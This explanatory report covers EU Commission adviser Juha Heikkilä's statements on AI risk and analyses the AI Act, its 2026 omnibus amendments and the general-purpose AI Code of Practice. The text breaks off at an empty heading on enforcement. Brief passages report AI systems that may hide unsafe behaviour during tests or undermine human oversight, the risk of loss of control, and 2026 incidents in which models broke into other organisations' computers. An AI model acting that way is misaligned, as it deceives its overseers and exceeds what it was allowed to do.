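# Juha Heikkilä on AI risk, the EU AI Act and international cooperation

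## Who Juha Heikkilä is and what his two roles involve

Juha Heikkilä is a European Commission official who has advised on the international side of the EU's AI policy. The Commission is the EU's executive body, which proposes EU laws and helps to enforce them. Heikkilä has also been the EU's nominee on the Expert Advisory Panel of the International AI Safety Report, which covers the science of advanced AI's capabilities and risks. He is neither a politician nor a researcher on AI risk. His statements matter because he is one of the people who speak for the EU when governments meet to discuss that risk, and because the EU has a binding AI law to explain to other governments.

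### From linguistics to the AI Office

According to a profile by PubAffairs Bruxelles, a Brussels policy outlet, Heikkilä did research in computational and corpus linguistics at the University of Helsinki, took a doctorate in linguistics at Cambridge and joined the Commission in 1998. He rose through the unit later called Robotics and Artificial Intelligence, which funded research on more flexible robots and other artificial systems, becoming its deputy head in 2008 and its head in May 2014.

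The OECD lists him among its AI experts. Its biographical page, *Juha Heikkilä*, describes his unit as instrumental in the Commission's 2018 AI strategy and the accompanying Coordinated Plan on AI. The unit also worked on the "ecosystem of excellence", the part of the Commission's later White Paper about research and investment, and dealt with the High-Level Expert Group on AI, whose outside members advised the Commission. Heikkilä oversaw a large funding programme that included a €700 million public-private partnership in robotics, and he worked on setting up another for AI, data and robotics. Most of this work concerned funding AI research. The biography does not mention any part in drafting the AI Act, which he now spends much of his time explaining.

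Heikkilä was Adviser for Artificial Intelligence by January 2024, but it is unclear whether he still holds that title in late 2026. The latest dated evidence is from July 2025, when the UK government listed him under that title and a conference in Geneva introduced him as the Commission's adviser on international aspects of AI. The European Commission's *European AI Office* page, revised after 7 May 2026, lists a post for an international affairs adviser but doesn't name the person in it. Undated biographies are of little help. The OECD's still gives his old title, head of the robotics unit, above a text that calls him an adviser.

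The post is in the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models and also handles AI research, innovation and international policy. The office has more than 125 staff in six units: excellence in AI and robotics, regulation and compliance, AI safety, innovation and policy coordination, AI for societal good, and AI in health and life science. On its organisation chart, two advisers, one for science and one for international affairs, are outside these units, so the international adviser is not part of the teams that examine models and check compliance.

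The rapporteur's summary in *AI Governance Day*, the record of a 2024 event held by the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, says Heikkilä described the AI Office's scope as much broader than that of the AI safety institutes. Those institutes are government-backed bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. The office's staffing supports his description, as Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that a little over a quarter of staff work on AI safety. The office's director, Lucilla Sioli, explained the reasoning for this breadth in CSIS's *Inside Europe's AI Strategy with EU AI Office Director Lucilla Sioli*, where she described innovation policy and trust policy as "two sides of the same coin".

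### The AI Act in outline

The AI Act is the EU's 2024 regulation on AI, and it applies to anyone placing AI on the EU market, wherever they are based. It takes a risk-based approach, with stricter rules where the expected harm is greater and none where it is minimal. The European Commission's *AI Act* page sets out four levels of risk for AI systems, meaning applications that people put to some use. At the highest level, the Act bans nine practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the untargeted scraping of images to build facial recognition databases. Eight of the bans took effect in February 2025. The ninth, on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, takes effect in December 2026. The second level covers high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or helps a surgical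 robot to operate, which must meet requirements before sale. The third level, which includes deepfakes, carries transparency duties, and the fourth covers everything else and is largely free of obligations. Enforcement for AI systems is mostly national. According to the European AI Office's *EU AI Act* slides, member states designate the supervisors, and an AI Board of member-state representatives coordinates them.

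General-purpose AI models fit this ladder badly, since the same model can be used in a homework helper and in a hiring tool. The Act therefore covers them in a separate chapter. Their providers generally have transparency duties, and there are further duties for the most capable models, which pose what the Act calls systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm. The AI Office enforces these duties. The Commission can evaluate a model, demand information and corrective measures from its provider, and impose sanctions. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the office's full powers would take effect in August 2026, Agence Europe reported. If a firm builds a recruitment tool on another company's model, a national authority oversees the firm's tool, while the AI Office oversees the company that made the model.

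### The Expert Advisory Panel

Heikkilä's second role involves no enforcement. After the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British government commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair an international report on the safety of advanced AI. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second on 3 February 2026.

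The 30 countries invited to Bletchley, including the UK, each have a place on the panel, as do the EU, the OECD and the United Nations. Their nominees do very different jobs. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* membership notice, last updated on 4 July 2025, lists a Sony executive for Japan, the head of a research centre for Germany and a Commerce Department lawyer for the United States. Australia and the Philippines had yet to nominate anyone at that point. The EU chose Heikkilä, an official in the AI Office.

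That notice dates from between the two full editions. It shows that he was on the panel while work on the second was under way, but not whether he advised on the first or was still a member when the second appeared.

Members advise the chair on the report's content, and they share and promote its findings at home. Bengio and a large team of experts produce the report. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024) notice on principles and procedures calls for a collaborative effort to reach consensus and allows the report to note dissenting views where differences persist. A seat on the panel is therefore weak evidence that a member agrees with any particular finding, and even weaker evidence that the member's government does. The United States, for example, had a nominee on the list in July 2025 but withheld its support from the second edition seven months later. The sources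 found do not show what advice Heikkilä gave or whether he dissented.

The report he was advising on, by Bengio and his colleagues, sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into three groups. The first is malicious use, which includes scams, deepfakes, cyberattacks and help with biological weapons. The second is malfunction, which covers ordinary unreliability and the possibility that future systems hide unsafe behaviour during tests or undermine human oversight. The third is systemic risk, which includes disruption of the labour market. An update in October 2025 added new evidence on how hard advanced systems are to monitor and control. The report leaves the choice of policy to governments, but points out that rules made before there is clear evidence of a risk may turn out to be useless, while waiting for that evidence may mean acting too late.

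### What he has said, and how it reached the public

Heikkilä's public record on AI risk is small and comes almost entirely from four events. Most of it consists of other people's accounts of what he said or automatic captions.

The earliest is a business conference in Luxembourg on 23 January 2024, where he presented the coming AI Act. Chronicle.lu, a local news site, covered the talk in *EC to agree AI guiding principles, code of conduct with G7* (2024), mostly in paraphrase. The account is useful but needs checking against the law, because it puts education and vocational training among the lower-risk uses that need only transparency. The European Commission lists AI that decides access to education, or scores exams, as high-risk. Heikkilä may have simplified, but it seems likelier that the reporter misunderstood a slide, since the Act's categories were his subject that day.

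There is a single page from the ITU's 2024 event. The rapporteur summarizes the talk in a few sentences and includes two direct quotations, one about enforcement and one about trust.

The records of the two 2025 panels come closest to his own words. In June he spoke at the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), the UN's annual meeting on internet policy. The IGF published the session's captions as *Open Forum #30 High-level review of AI governance including the discussion* (2025), with a warning that they are not an authoritative record. They do contain errors, such as "AR" for "AI" and a garbled version of "recent months". On 10 July he joined a half-hour panel on advanced AI in Geneva, and Digital Watch's *From principles to practice* (2025) has a transcript, a short summary and a longer session report. The session report attributes a list of risks to one panellist, Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University,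 while the transcript and short summary attribute it to another, Brian Tse. The transcript also has errors, and runs the opening of one of Heikkilä's answers into the moderator's question.

Even so, the sources agree where they overlap. The ITU's rapporteur quoted him in 2024 as calling trust "the sine qua non for uptake", and uptake the condition for any benefits. In the Geneva transcript, a year later, he makes the same argument with the same Latin phrase. *Governing advanced AI in practice*, Acosta's article for the ITU about the Geneva panel, also reports the points Heikkilä makes in the transcript on trust, on updating the law and on following up on whether measures work. The record is good enough to establish his main arguments, but it is a poor basis for any claim that depends on a single word.

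Heikkilä also gave a half-hour keynote at a CERN symposium in September 2023, but searches found only its title, *The EU AI Strategy* (2023), and its slot in the programme. They found no record of his remarks at the International AI Summit in Brussels the same year, where he was a listed speaker, or at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Virkkunen represented the EU in New Delhi, according to the European Commission's *Executive Vice-President Virkkunen in India for summit on artificial intelligence* (2026). CADE's *EU AI Office to host two sessions at India AI Impact Summit*, published before the event, lists two planned panels, one on innovation in the public sector and one on the governance of advanced AI. It is unknown whether Heikkilä took part in either.

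### Speaking for an institution

When Heikkilä explains why Europe regulates AI, he usually says "we". In Geneva he said "we felt that for ensuring trust legislation was necessary". Such statements are strong evidence of how the Commission justifies its law to other governments and to companies. They are much weaker evidence of what Heikkilä privately believes, because an official in his post would be expected to make them whether or not he agreed. Repetition adds little evidence of his own views, since institutions give their representatives settled positions to present.

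It is just as easy to mistake the Commission's views for Heikkilä's own. The Commission publishes a great deal about AI, and the fact that he works there doesn't make any of it his opinion.

Remarks that Heikkilä marks as his own, or that depart from the official position, would be more telling. The record has one clear case of a remark he marks as his own. At the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), an audience member asked how governing AI differs from governing the internet. Heikkilä replied that much of AI, such as robots and autonomous vehicles, is not on the internet, and that many of its problems have no counterpart there. "I would personally see those as broadly different", he said, according to the IGF captions. He also says "I think" fairly often, for instance when he calls for fewer overlapping international initiatives, but in speech that phrase may only soften a statement. The record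 contains no open break with the Commission's position.

There is even less evidence of Heikkilä's views on the gravest risks. Tse, who heads the AI safety organisation Concordia AI, opened the Geneva panel with four dangers drawn partly from the International AI Safety Report, including the loss of human control over AI. Heikkilä, an adviser to that report's chair, spoke three times afterwards and did not mention loss of control. Little can be inferred from this, because he was answering the moderator's questions about putting governance into practice, the lessons of the AI Act and priorities for the coming year. Chronicle.lu's account of the Luxembourg talk comes closest to the subject. It describes AI as opaque and sometimes unpredictable and autonomous, with risks for safety and fundamental rights. That is a general case for regulation and does not show how likely he thinks a catastrophe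 is. No estimate by him, public or private, was found.

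## His case that the AI Act restrains harm without holding back innovation

Heikkilä has said far more about innovation than about catastrophe. His fullest defence of the AI Act is in the IGF's captions from June 2025. He said the Act "only intervenes where it's necessary" because it regulates uses of AI rather than the technology itself. He called it innovation-friendly because "80% according to our estimate, maybe 85%" of AI systems would be unaffected. He said the same rules apply to everyone who places a system on the EU market, "whether they are European, Asian, American, you name it". He also argued that the Act prevents a patchwork of rules, because "they", apparently the member states, would otherwise have regulated AI themselves.

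Heikkilä's argument ends with the point he made to the ITU audience in 2024, that people won't use AI they don't trust, and AI that isn't used brings no benefits. This adds a positive case for the Act to his defence of it. On this argument, the Act spares companies the 27 national laws they might otherwise have faced, places no new burden on most developers, and brings the rest customers who would otherwise have stayed away. If all of this is right, even a firm with strict duties under the Act, such as one selling hiring software, could gain more than it loses.

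The small share of AI systems affected by the Act is a merit only if lawmakers picked the right ones. The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment reports that 42.5% of respondents to a public consultation supported limiting new requirements to high-risk applications, while 30.6% had doubts. More civil society organisations opposed the limit than supported it, and several warned of loopholes for applications classed as low-risk.

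### Where the 80 to 85% comes from

"Our estimate" probably refers to that impact assessment, though Heikkilä did not cite it. The Commission expected "no more than 5% to 15%" of applications to face the high-risk requirements, which leaves 85 to 95% outside them. Heikkilä gave a slightly more cautious range, perhaps because some systems outside the high-risk class, such as chatbots, are still subject to transparency duties.

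Nobody had counted systems to get this number, which reflected the drafters' intentions more than any measurement. Officials needed it to estimate the total cost of the law. They had calculated that compliance would cost about €3 billion if the law covered every AI application, and they scaled this down to between €100 million and €500 million for the high-risk ones. Lawmakers had not yet settled the list of high-risk uses, so the officials reasoned from the principle that such uses would be exceptional. A supporting study for the Commission assumed a share of 10% of AI investment, but Voss (2022), a German member of the European Parliament, quotes its caveat that "the actual proportion is unknown".

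The first detailed check was *Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023), by appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI in industry. It covered 106 systems from a public library, spanning ten business functions such as purchasing, marketing and human resources. It assessed whether each system counted as AI under the Act, whether it fell within the Act's scope, whether the Act would ban it and, if not, whether it was high-risk. The law was still under negotiation, so the assessment used the drafts of the Commission, Parliament and Council. It classed 19 systems (18%) as high-risk, 44 (42%) as low-risk and one as possibly prohibited. The other 42 (40%) were unclear.

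The share of the sample that would escape the high-risk rules depends on the unclear cases. It would be 81%, almost exactly Heikkilä's lower figure, if they were all low-risk, but only 42% if they were all high-risk. In appliedAI's discussions with European institutions, it appeared that most of the unclear cases could be low-risk, which helps his case. But appliedAI's low-risk class includes systems with transparency duties, and those are not strictly "unaffected".

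The sample was also narrow. The appliedAI Institute's *Risk Classification Database* page describes the systems as mainly industrial and skewed towards Germany. The analysis also predates Article 6(3) of the final law, which exempts some systems in sensitive areas from the high-risk class when they pose no significant risk. An academic paper, *Quantitative study about the estimated impact of the AI Act* (2023), applied the Commission's 2021 draft to a different but also unrepresentative list of German AI products and projects and found that the Act would regulate about 30% of them.

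A larger study seems to contradict the Commission's estimate of 5 to 15%. The appliedAI Institute's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* (2026) used a language model and legal reviewers to classify 2,451 uses of AI by 628 German start-ups. Of the 559 firms on which it could reach a conclusion, 25.4% were high-risk, 26.3% had transparency duties and 48.3% were low-risk. The institute concluded that the Commission's estimate does not apply to German AI start-ups.

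But the institute classified each firm by its riskiest use, while the Commission and Heikkilä were talking about systems. The firms had about four uses each. If 17% of uses carried some duty and were scattered at random, the chance that all four of a firm's uses were free of duties would be 0.83 to the fourth power, or about 47%, close to the 48.3% that the institute found. Its result is therefore compatible with 83% of systems being unaffected. That reading is generous, because risky uses cluster in the same firms (a company that makes one medical device tends to make another), so the affected share must be higher than 17%. However, the researchers also ignored the Article 6(3) exemptions, which makes the affected share look larger than it is.

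Heikkilä's figure is plausible as the share of systems that fall outside the high-risk rules, but probably too high as the share that the Act does not affect at all.

Even a correct figure would be weak evidence that the Act is friendly to innovation. It counts a spam filter and a diagnostic tool as one system each, regardless of their value. The burden is also very uneven. In appliedAI's 2023 sample, nine of the ten human resources systems were high-risk, compared with none of the fourteen in marketing and sales. Uncertainty can also deter firms that the rules would not have affected. Vendors told appliedAI that companies were very reluctant to use AI if it might be high-risk. The Commission was slow to resolve this uncertainty. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Draft guidelines clarify which AI systems are high risk* (2026), it was taking comments on draft guidance until 23 June 2026, less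 than six weeks before most high-risk rules were originally due to apply.

### Do people need to trust AI before they use it?

Taken literally, "sine qua non" means that nobody uses AI without trusting it, which seems too strong for chatbots. A person can be wary of AI in general and still be happy to let it tidy up an email, because a bad result is easy to spot and does little harm. More trust might still lead people to use AI more.

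The argument is stronger in medicine and public services, where the Act's stricter duties are concentrated. A patient usually can't check a diagnostic system's output, and a hospital that buys one has to answer for the harm if it fails, so hospitals have good reason to want outside assurance first. The argument fits public services less well, because people applying for benefits often can't refuse the agency's software. It can spread without their trust, though a scandal may still end its use.

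The Commission makes a narrower version of the argument in its impact assessment, and it is more convincing than the slogan. The Commission predicts that higher trust in AI will mostly help small, little-known firms, since large platforms already have customers who trust them. It also expects business customers to value the assurance that they are not buying a legal risk. This is a sensible explanation of why a certificate might help sell software. It is not yet known whether the Act will produce that trust, because the main high-risk duties do not apply until December 2027. Vendors told appliedAI of reluctance among buyers, which suggests that the prospect of regulation can also deter customers.

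### The same rules for everyone

Heikkilä's claim about equal treatment describes the law correctly, but Gabriele Mazzini, who led the drafting of the Act at the Commission, argues that equal duties weigh more heavily on small firms. In Brighteye's *The inside story of the EU's AI Act*, an interview on an investor's website, he says that the Act has no exemption based on turnover and that its "one-size-fits-all" approach to responsibility ends up favouring large, well-resourced companies. He would have preferred duties that rise with a company's size.

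The Commission considered exempting small firms in 2021 but decided against it, arguing that a small company's software can reach millions of people and that an exemption would undermine trust. The Act does give small firms some help, including simpler documentation, lower fees and easier access to regulatory sandboxes, where they can test products under supervision. It is unclear how much money this will save them.

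Equal treatment inside the EU also does little to address the worry about competitiveness outside it. An American start-up can grow at home and comply with the EU's rules once it can afford to, while a German one will usually face them in its first market. Andreas Liebl, appliedAI's managing director, had this in mind when he wrote in the 2023 study that the Act meant a "systemic disadvantage" for European industry in the global race, though he supported its aims.

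The argument about fragmentation is stronger. Despite his criticism, Mazzini told IESE Insight, a business school's magazine, that a common framework was needed to avoid barriers between member states. The impact assessment illustrates the cost of fragmentation with the example of VAT registration, which costs €2,500 to €4,000 a year in each country and €80,000 to €90,000 for the whole EU. Nobody can prove how many countries would have passed their own AI laws, but it is hard to believe that none would have.

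The Act could not remove the overlaps between the EU's own laws. *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025), a policy brief, describes the EU's digital rules as a "thicket" of entangled and partly contradictory acts. Companies now have a single AI law to follow, but because enforcement is mostly national, authorities may interpret it differently.

### What compliance costs

The Commission's own documents give very different figures for the cost of compliance. The impact assessment puts the extra cost of a high-risk system at €6,000 to €7,000, about 4% of an assumed development cost of €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 if an outside body has to review it. The 2021 *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, which Renda and colleagues wrote for the Commission, puts the first-year cost for a company of 50 people at €216,000 to €319,000 for a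 single product.

The figures differ because the smaller one covers the additional work on each system, while the larger one is for a company without a quality management system, meaning documented procedures for controlling how it builds and checks its products. Such a company has to create these procedures, pay for audits and employ someone full-time to maintain them.

Critics prefer the larger figure, which has weaknesses of its own. It relies heavily on the estimates of one medical software specialist at Philips, and it assumes outside audits that most providers of stand-alone high-risk systems do not need, because the law lets them check their own compliance. Without the audits and outside reviews, the figure is still roughly €155,000 to €230,000. The study leaves out external legal fees and the cost of reaching the market late, and it values staff time at €32 an hour, which most experts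 at its workshop thought too low. For a start-up's first high-risk product, the critics' figure is closer to the truth than the Commission's headline figure. Renda and colleagues warned that such costs could be a barrier to entry, and some of the companies they interviewed said they might avoid regulated AI altogether. The impact assessment nevertheless concluded that the requirements would not create such a barrier.

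There is less evidence that the Act has delayed products. The best-known delays, when Apple and Meta held back AI assistants in Europe in 2024, arose from the EU's competition and data protection rules. There is also no evidence that investors have pulled out. The appliedAI Institute found that high-risk start-ups had raised an average of €7.2 million, compared with €5.7 million for low-risk ones, but it collected those figures in July 2024, the month before the Act entered into force, so they don't measure how investors responded to it.

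### The 2026 omnibus

In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the Act as part of a package of changes to EU digital law. Virkkunen had earlier opposed any delay, according to MLex's *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters*. The amending law, known as the digital omnibus on AI, is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), six days before most of the high-risk duties would have begun.

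It mainly delays when rules take effect. The date for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software, moves from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The date for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, moves from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

The official reason was a lack of technical standards. A company that follows the EU's harmonised standards is legally presumed to comply, so without them it has to work out for itself what the law's general requirements mean. Marcelin (2026) reports in the European Parliament research service's *AI Act – Implementation timeline* that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, and the others were still in development.

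The omnibus also changed some of the substance:

- Machinery leaves the Act's full high-risk regime. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, a commentary on an unofficial website, explains that the Commission must write equivalent duties into machinery law, to apply by August 2028.
- Where other product laws contain similar requirements for AI, the Commission can limit the Act's application to avoid duplication, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).
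- National authorities have until August 2027 to set up regulatory sandboxes.
- Companies get a broader legal basis for using personal data to detect bias, and the AI Office gets a larger role in enforcement, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains.
- The law adds the ninth of the Act's bans, on sexual deepfakes and child abuse material.

The changes did not satisfy critics who think the Act is too heavy. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls them "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has only gained time and that the demands on high-risk systems remain excessive.

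The opposite complaint is that the delay weakens protection for people who had been promised it. Job applicants and students will wait another 16 months for safeguards against faulty screening and scoring. Some may wait longer, because the Act generally covers high-risk systems already on the market only if their design later changes significantly. Every month of delay lets more systems onto the market that may never have to comply. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Simplifying European AI Regulation*, the longer study behind the policy brief, argues for a middle course that would simplify regulation by making rules more precise and responsibilities clearer, without deregulation.

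The omnibus partly supports Heikkilä's claim and partly weakens it. Lawmakers kept the risk-based approach and did not shrink the high-risk category across the board, which suggests that they still accept the basic design he was defending. But they accepted that companies in that category could not reasonably comply on the original timetable, and by making changes for machinery and overlapping product laws, they conceded that some of the burden was unnecessary. No comment by Heikkilä on the omnibus was found. When he called the Act innovation-friendly in June 2025, its high-risk rules did not yet apply to anyone, and the first deadline for the standards had passed two months earlier.

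## The rules for the most capable models and the Code of Practice

Heikkilä's description of the Act as a light and targeted law depends on a distinction he drew in June 2025, when he said, according to the IGF captions, that the Act "does not regulate the technology itself, it regulates use of AI". That is true of most of the law. The same software has to meet the high-risk requirements if it ranks job applicants but not if it ranks recipes. The ban on emotion recognition applies only in workplaces and schools.

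The AI Act's chapter on general-purpose AI models places duties on the company that makes the model, whatever its customers do with it. The strictest duties depend on how capable the model is, which the law measures mainly by the amount of computation that went into training, regardless of how the model is used. The duties also start early. Before the Paris AI summit in February 2025, the European Commission announced that its Code of Practice, a voluntary document that helps providers show compliance, would set risk measures "throughout the model's lifecycle". The academic article *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* describes the Act's approach to these models as a shift from reactive to proactive governance.

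Lena-Maria Böswald, of the think tank interface, makes a similar point about ChatGPT. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises her argument that the EU's Digital Services Act can deal with risks from the product's design and use, but doesn't regulate how companies build or train models. She thinks the EU still needs the AI Act for that.

Heikkilä's statement would have been accurate in 2021, because the Commission's original proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models. Lawmakers added one after the release of ChatGPT, despite opposition. In its *Joint statement* (2023), published in November, the industry association DIGITALEUROPE called such models one of two unresolved issues. That month, France, Germany and Italy argued that the Act should regulate applications of AI and not the technology, which is nearly Heikkilä's wording. They lost that argument, at least for the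 most capable models.

A defender could reply that Heikkilä was giving a short answer about AI systems, and that his next claim, about the 80 to 85% that escape the rules, was also about systems. A better legal reply is that the model duties depend on a company's action, placing a model on the EU market. The Act exempts research and testing before that point, bans no type of model and sets no ceiling on capability. This narrows the disagreement, but a maker that sells its model in Europe owes the duties regardless of how the model is used. It would be more accurate to say that the Act regulates certain uses of AI and, separately, the makers of general-purpose models. Heikkilä evidently knew about the rules for makers, because he described the Code in Geneva the following month.

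### How a model comes under the strictest rules

Under the Act, a systemic risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale through the products that other companies build on the model.

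Capability is hard to measure, so the law uses training compute as a stand-in. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as a multiplication. Training compute is commonly estimated by multiplying six operations by the number of parameters (adjustable numbers inside the model) and by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data.

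Meta's Llama 3.1 models, from 2024, show how this works. The largest has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

That is almost four times the threshold. The 70-billion-parameter version, trained on about 15 trillion tokens, comes to 6.3 × 10^24, which is below the threshold. The two models have the same maker and similar training data, but the law presumes systemic risk only for the larger one.

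A provider whose model crosses the compute threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, and can argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for example because of its test results or its number of business users. This matters when a company trains a small model on the outputs of a large one and gets much of the large model's ability with a fraction of the compute. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from its Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts. According to the European Commission, the panel includes Bengio, the chair whom Heikkilä advises, so Bengio also advises Heikkilä's office.

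Every provider of a general-purpose model has to document it, inform the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, with some relief for open-source models. Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk. Their providers must:

- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level;
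- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

Faisal (2026) reports in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* that fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million.

In 2024, Heikkilä described to the ITU audience how decentralised national bodies check high-risk systems before sale. For models, enforcement is centralised instead, and nobody has to approve a model before its release. The provider assesses its own model, and the AI Office can then question the result.

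### Two meanings of "systemic risk"

The AI Act uses "systemic risk" for large-scale harm from the most capable models, however that harm comes about. Bengio's International AI Safety Report uses the term only for diffuse effects on society, such as job losses. A model that helps someone build a biological weapon is therefore a systemic risk under the Act but a case of malicious use in the report.

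Both meanings came up within minutes of each other in Geneva. In the Digital Watch transcript, Tse uses "systemic risk" as the report does, for the effects of AI on jobs. The moderator, Sasha Rubel of Amazon Web Services, then uses the Act's vocabulary to ask Heikkilä about "thresholds, systemic risk" and the Code. Nobody pointed out the difference. A government that agrees to act on "systemic risk" at an international meeting could therefore mean retraining programmes while the EU means safety tests.

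### What the Code asks of companies

Article 55 states its duties in a few lines, and the Code of Practice turns them into procedures. The AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting, which began in July 2024. According to the European Commission, the process involved more than 1,400 participants, three rounds of consultation, over 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops. The Commission published the final Code on 10 July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models, while the Safety and Security chapter is only for those whose models carry systemic risk.

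That chapter names four risks that every signatory must examine:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model;
- cyber offence, meaning help with attacks on computer systems;
- harmful manipulation of large groups or of people who make important decisions.

In Bengio's report, all four belong under malicious use or malfunction, and none under systemic risk.

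A signatory first writes a framework that sets out how it will manage these risks and what level of risk it would accept. For each model, it then looks for further systemic risks, tests the model, estimates how likely and how severe the harms are, and adds safeguards. If the remaining risk is above the level it set, it shouldn't release the model. It reports its reasoning to the AI Office. It must also report serious incidents quickly, within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Because the company sets much of the standard against which it judges itself, the effectiveness of these rules depends heavily on whether the AI Office can recognize when an assessment has been made to suit the company.

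By August 2025 the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta declined to sign.

Heikkilä spoke in Geneva on the day the Code came out, and the Code is the only part of the regime for models on which he has said much. He called it a tool "to help facilitate compliance" and said that independent chairs had led the work on it, with more than 1,000 stakeholders. He stressed that it is flexible, because signatories can sometimes choose how to put safeguards in place, references to the state of the art leave room for new methods, and the Commission can revise the text. This description is fair. The law firm Paul, Weiss also found that the final version had less detail on risk frameworks than earlier drafts and put more weight on general principles. But this flexibility can also leave a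 company unsure of what it has to do.

Heikkilä said that following the Code would give companies "a presumption of compliance", which goes further than the law. Under Article 55, providers may rely on an approved code to demonstrate compliance, but only harmonised standards create a legal presumption. In practice the difference may be small, since the Commission promises signatories that enforcement will focus on whether they keep to the Code, but it would still matter to a company in a dispute with the AI Office.

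### His silence on catastrophic risk

Searches found no statement by Heikkilä on catastrophic risk, the compute threshold, the duties in Article 55, any of the Code's four named risks or the laboratory incidents of 2026. He came closest in Geneva, where he answered a question from Rubel by explaining how the Commission can update the Act's list of high-risk uses, and then turned to the Code. He didn't mention that the Commission can also change the compute threshold without a full revision of the law. At the IGF he mentioned "cooperation on AI safety" as one item in a list of international activities. His last dated remarks on AI risk are from July 2025, a year before models from two leading laboratories broke into other organisations' computers.

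The Commission therefore makes the public case for the regime. Virkkunen said in Dublin in October 2026 that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control", according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. Five days earlier the Commission had called a special meeting of the Scientific Panel to discuss loss of control, whether people can still monitor new models, and AI that improves itself, though nothing links Heikkilä to that meeting.

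### Objections from lawmakers, drafters and industry

In March 2025, while the experts were still drafting the Code, several politicians who had negotiated the Act wrote to Virkkunen in protest. They included Brando Benifei, who had steered the law through the European Parliament, and Axel Voss. The draft required providers to assess a short list of risks but let them decide whether to assess others, including risks to fundamental rights and democracy. The politicians objected that the Act names fundamental rights in its definition of systemic risk. In their view, high capability determines which companies have duties, and those companies must then assess the whole range of harms. They also argued that a voluntary code could not narrow what lawmakers had agreed.

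The law's text gives some support to both sides. It lists fundamental rights, but it also requires a systemic risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities. A biased hiring tool can do serious damage with an ordinary model, and the high-risk rules already cover it. Election manipulation is a harder case, because more capable models may be much better at it. The final Code partly addressed the critics' concerns. Manipulation is one of the four named risks, and signatories must follow a process for identifying others, including risks to fundamental rights. They still have much more discretion over these other risks than over the four. By February 2026, Benifei was explaining the Code to an audience in New Delhi. Digital Watch's *How the EU’s GPAI Code Shapes Safe and Trustworthy AI Governance* (2026) summarises him as saying that the Code's rules address both existential risks and systemic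 risks to democracy.

The experts who drafted the risk chapters published their own concerns on the same day as the Code. MLex's *Experts call for regular reviews, risk priorities for EU's code* (2025) reports that they wanted a higher compute threshold, a mechanism for regular reviews, a foresight team and a dramatic increase in the AI Office's staff and resources.

Safety experts have reason to want a higher threshold, because the Act is aimed at the most advanced models and a fixed threshold catches more and more ordinary ones as training runs grow. A small office would then spend its time on models that are no longer near the frontier. The argument against raising the threshold is that developers keep getting more ability out of the same compute, so a higher one could miss dangerous models. The power to designate models below the threshold partly addresses this, provided the office has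 the staff to spot them. In July 2026 the Commission's page on the Code still gave the threshold as 10^25. The Commission has promised to review the Code at least every two years, which is slow for this technology.

Industry complains that the rules are too heavy. DIGITALEUROPE warned in 2023 that only 8% of European companies used AI and that Europe needed firms able to lead with general-purpose models. On Heikkilä's IGF panel, Melinda Claybaugh, Meta's director of privacy and AI policy, said some of the early debate had focused solely on "advanced frontier risks" and asked for more attention to benefits. The next month Meta refused to sign the Code, saying it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

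The Commission replies that the Code is voluntary and adds no obligations. This is legally correct, since a company can refuse to sign and show compliance in another way. But the Code is more specific than Article 55. One of its commitments requires signatories to assign four kinds of responsibility for risk, fund the people who hold them and promote a healthy "risk culture", a phrase that does not appear in the article. Fifteen months after the Code came out, the European Commission published a legal study of that one commitment, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), with a checklist for the measure most in need of clarification. Meta's complaint about uncertainty therefore had some merit. The complaint about burden is weaker, because the Safety and Security chapter applies only to the few companies that can afford to train models at this scale, and most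 European firms will never come under it.

### Enforcement since August 2026

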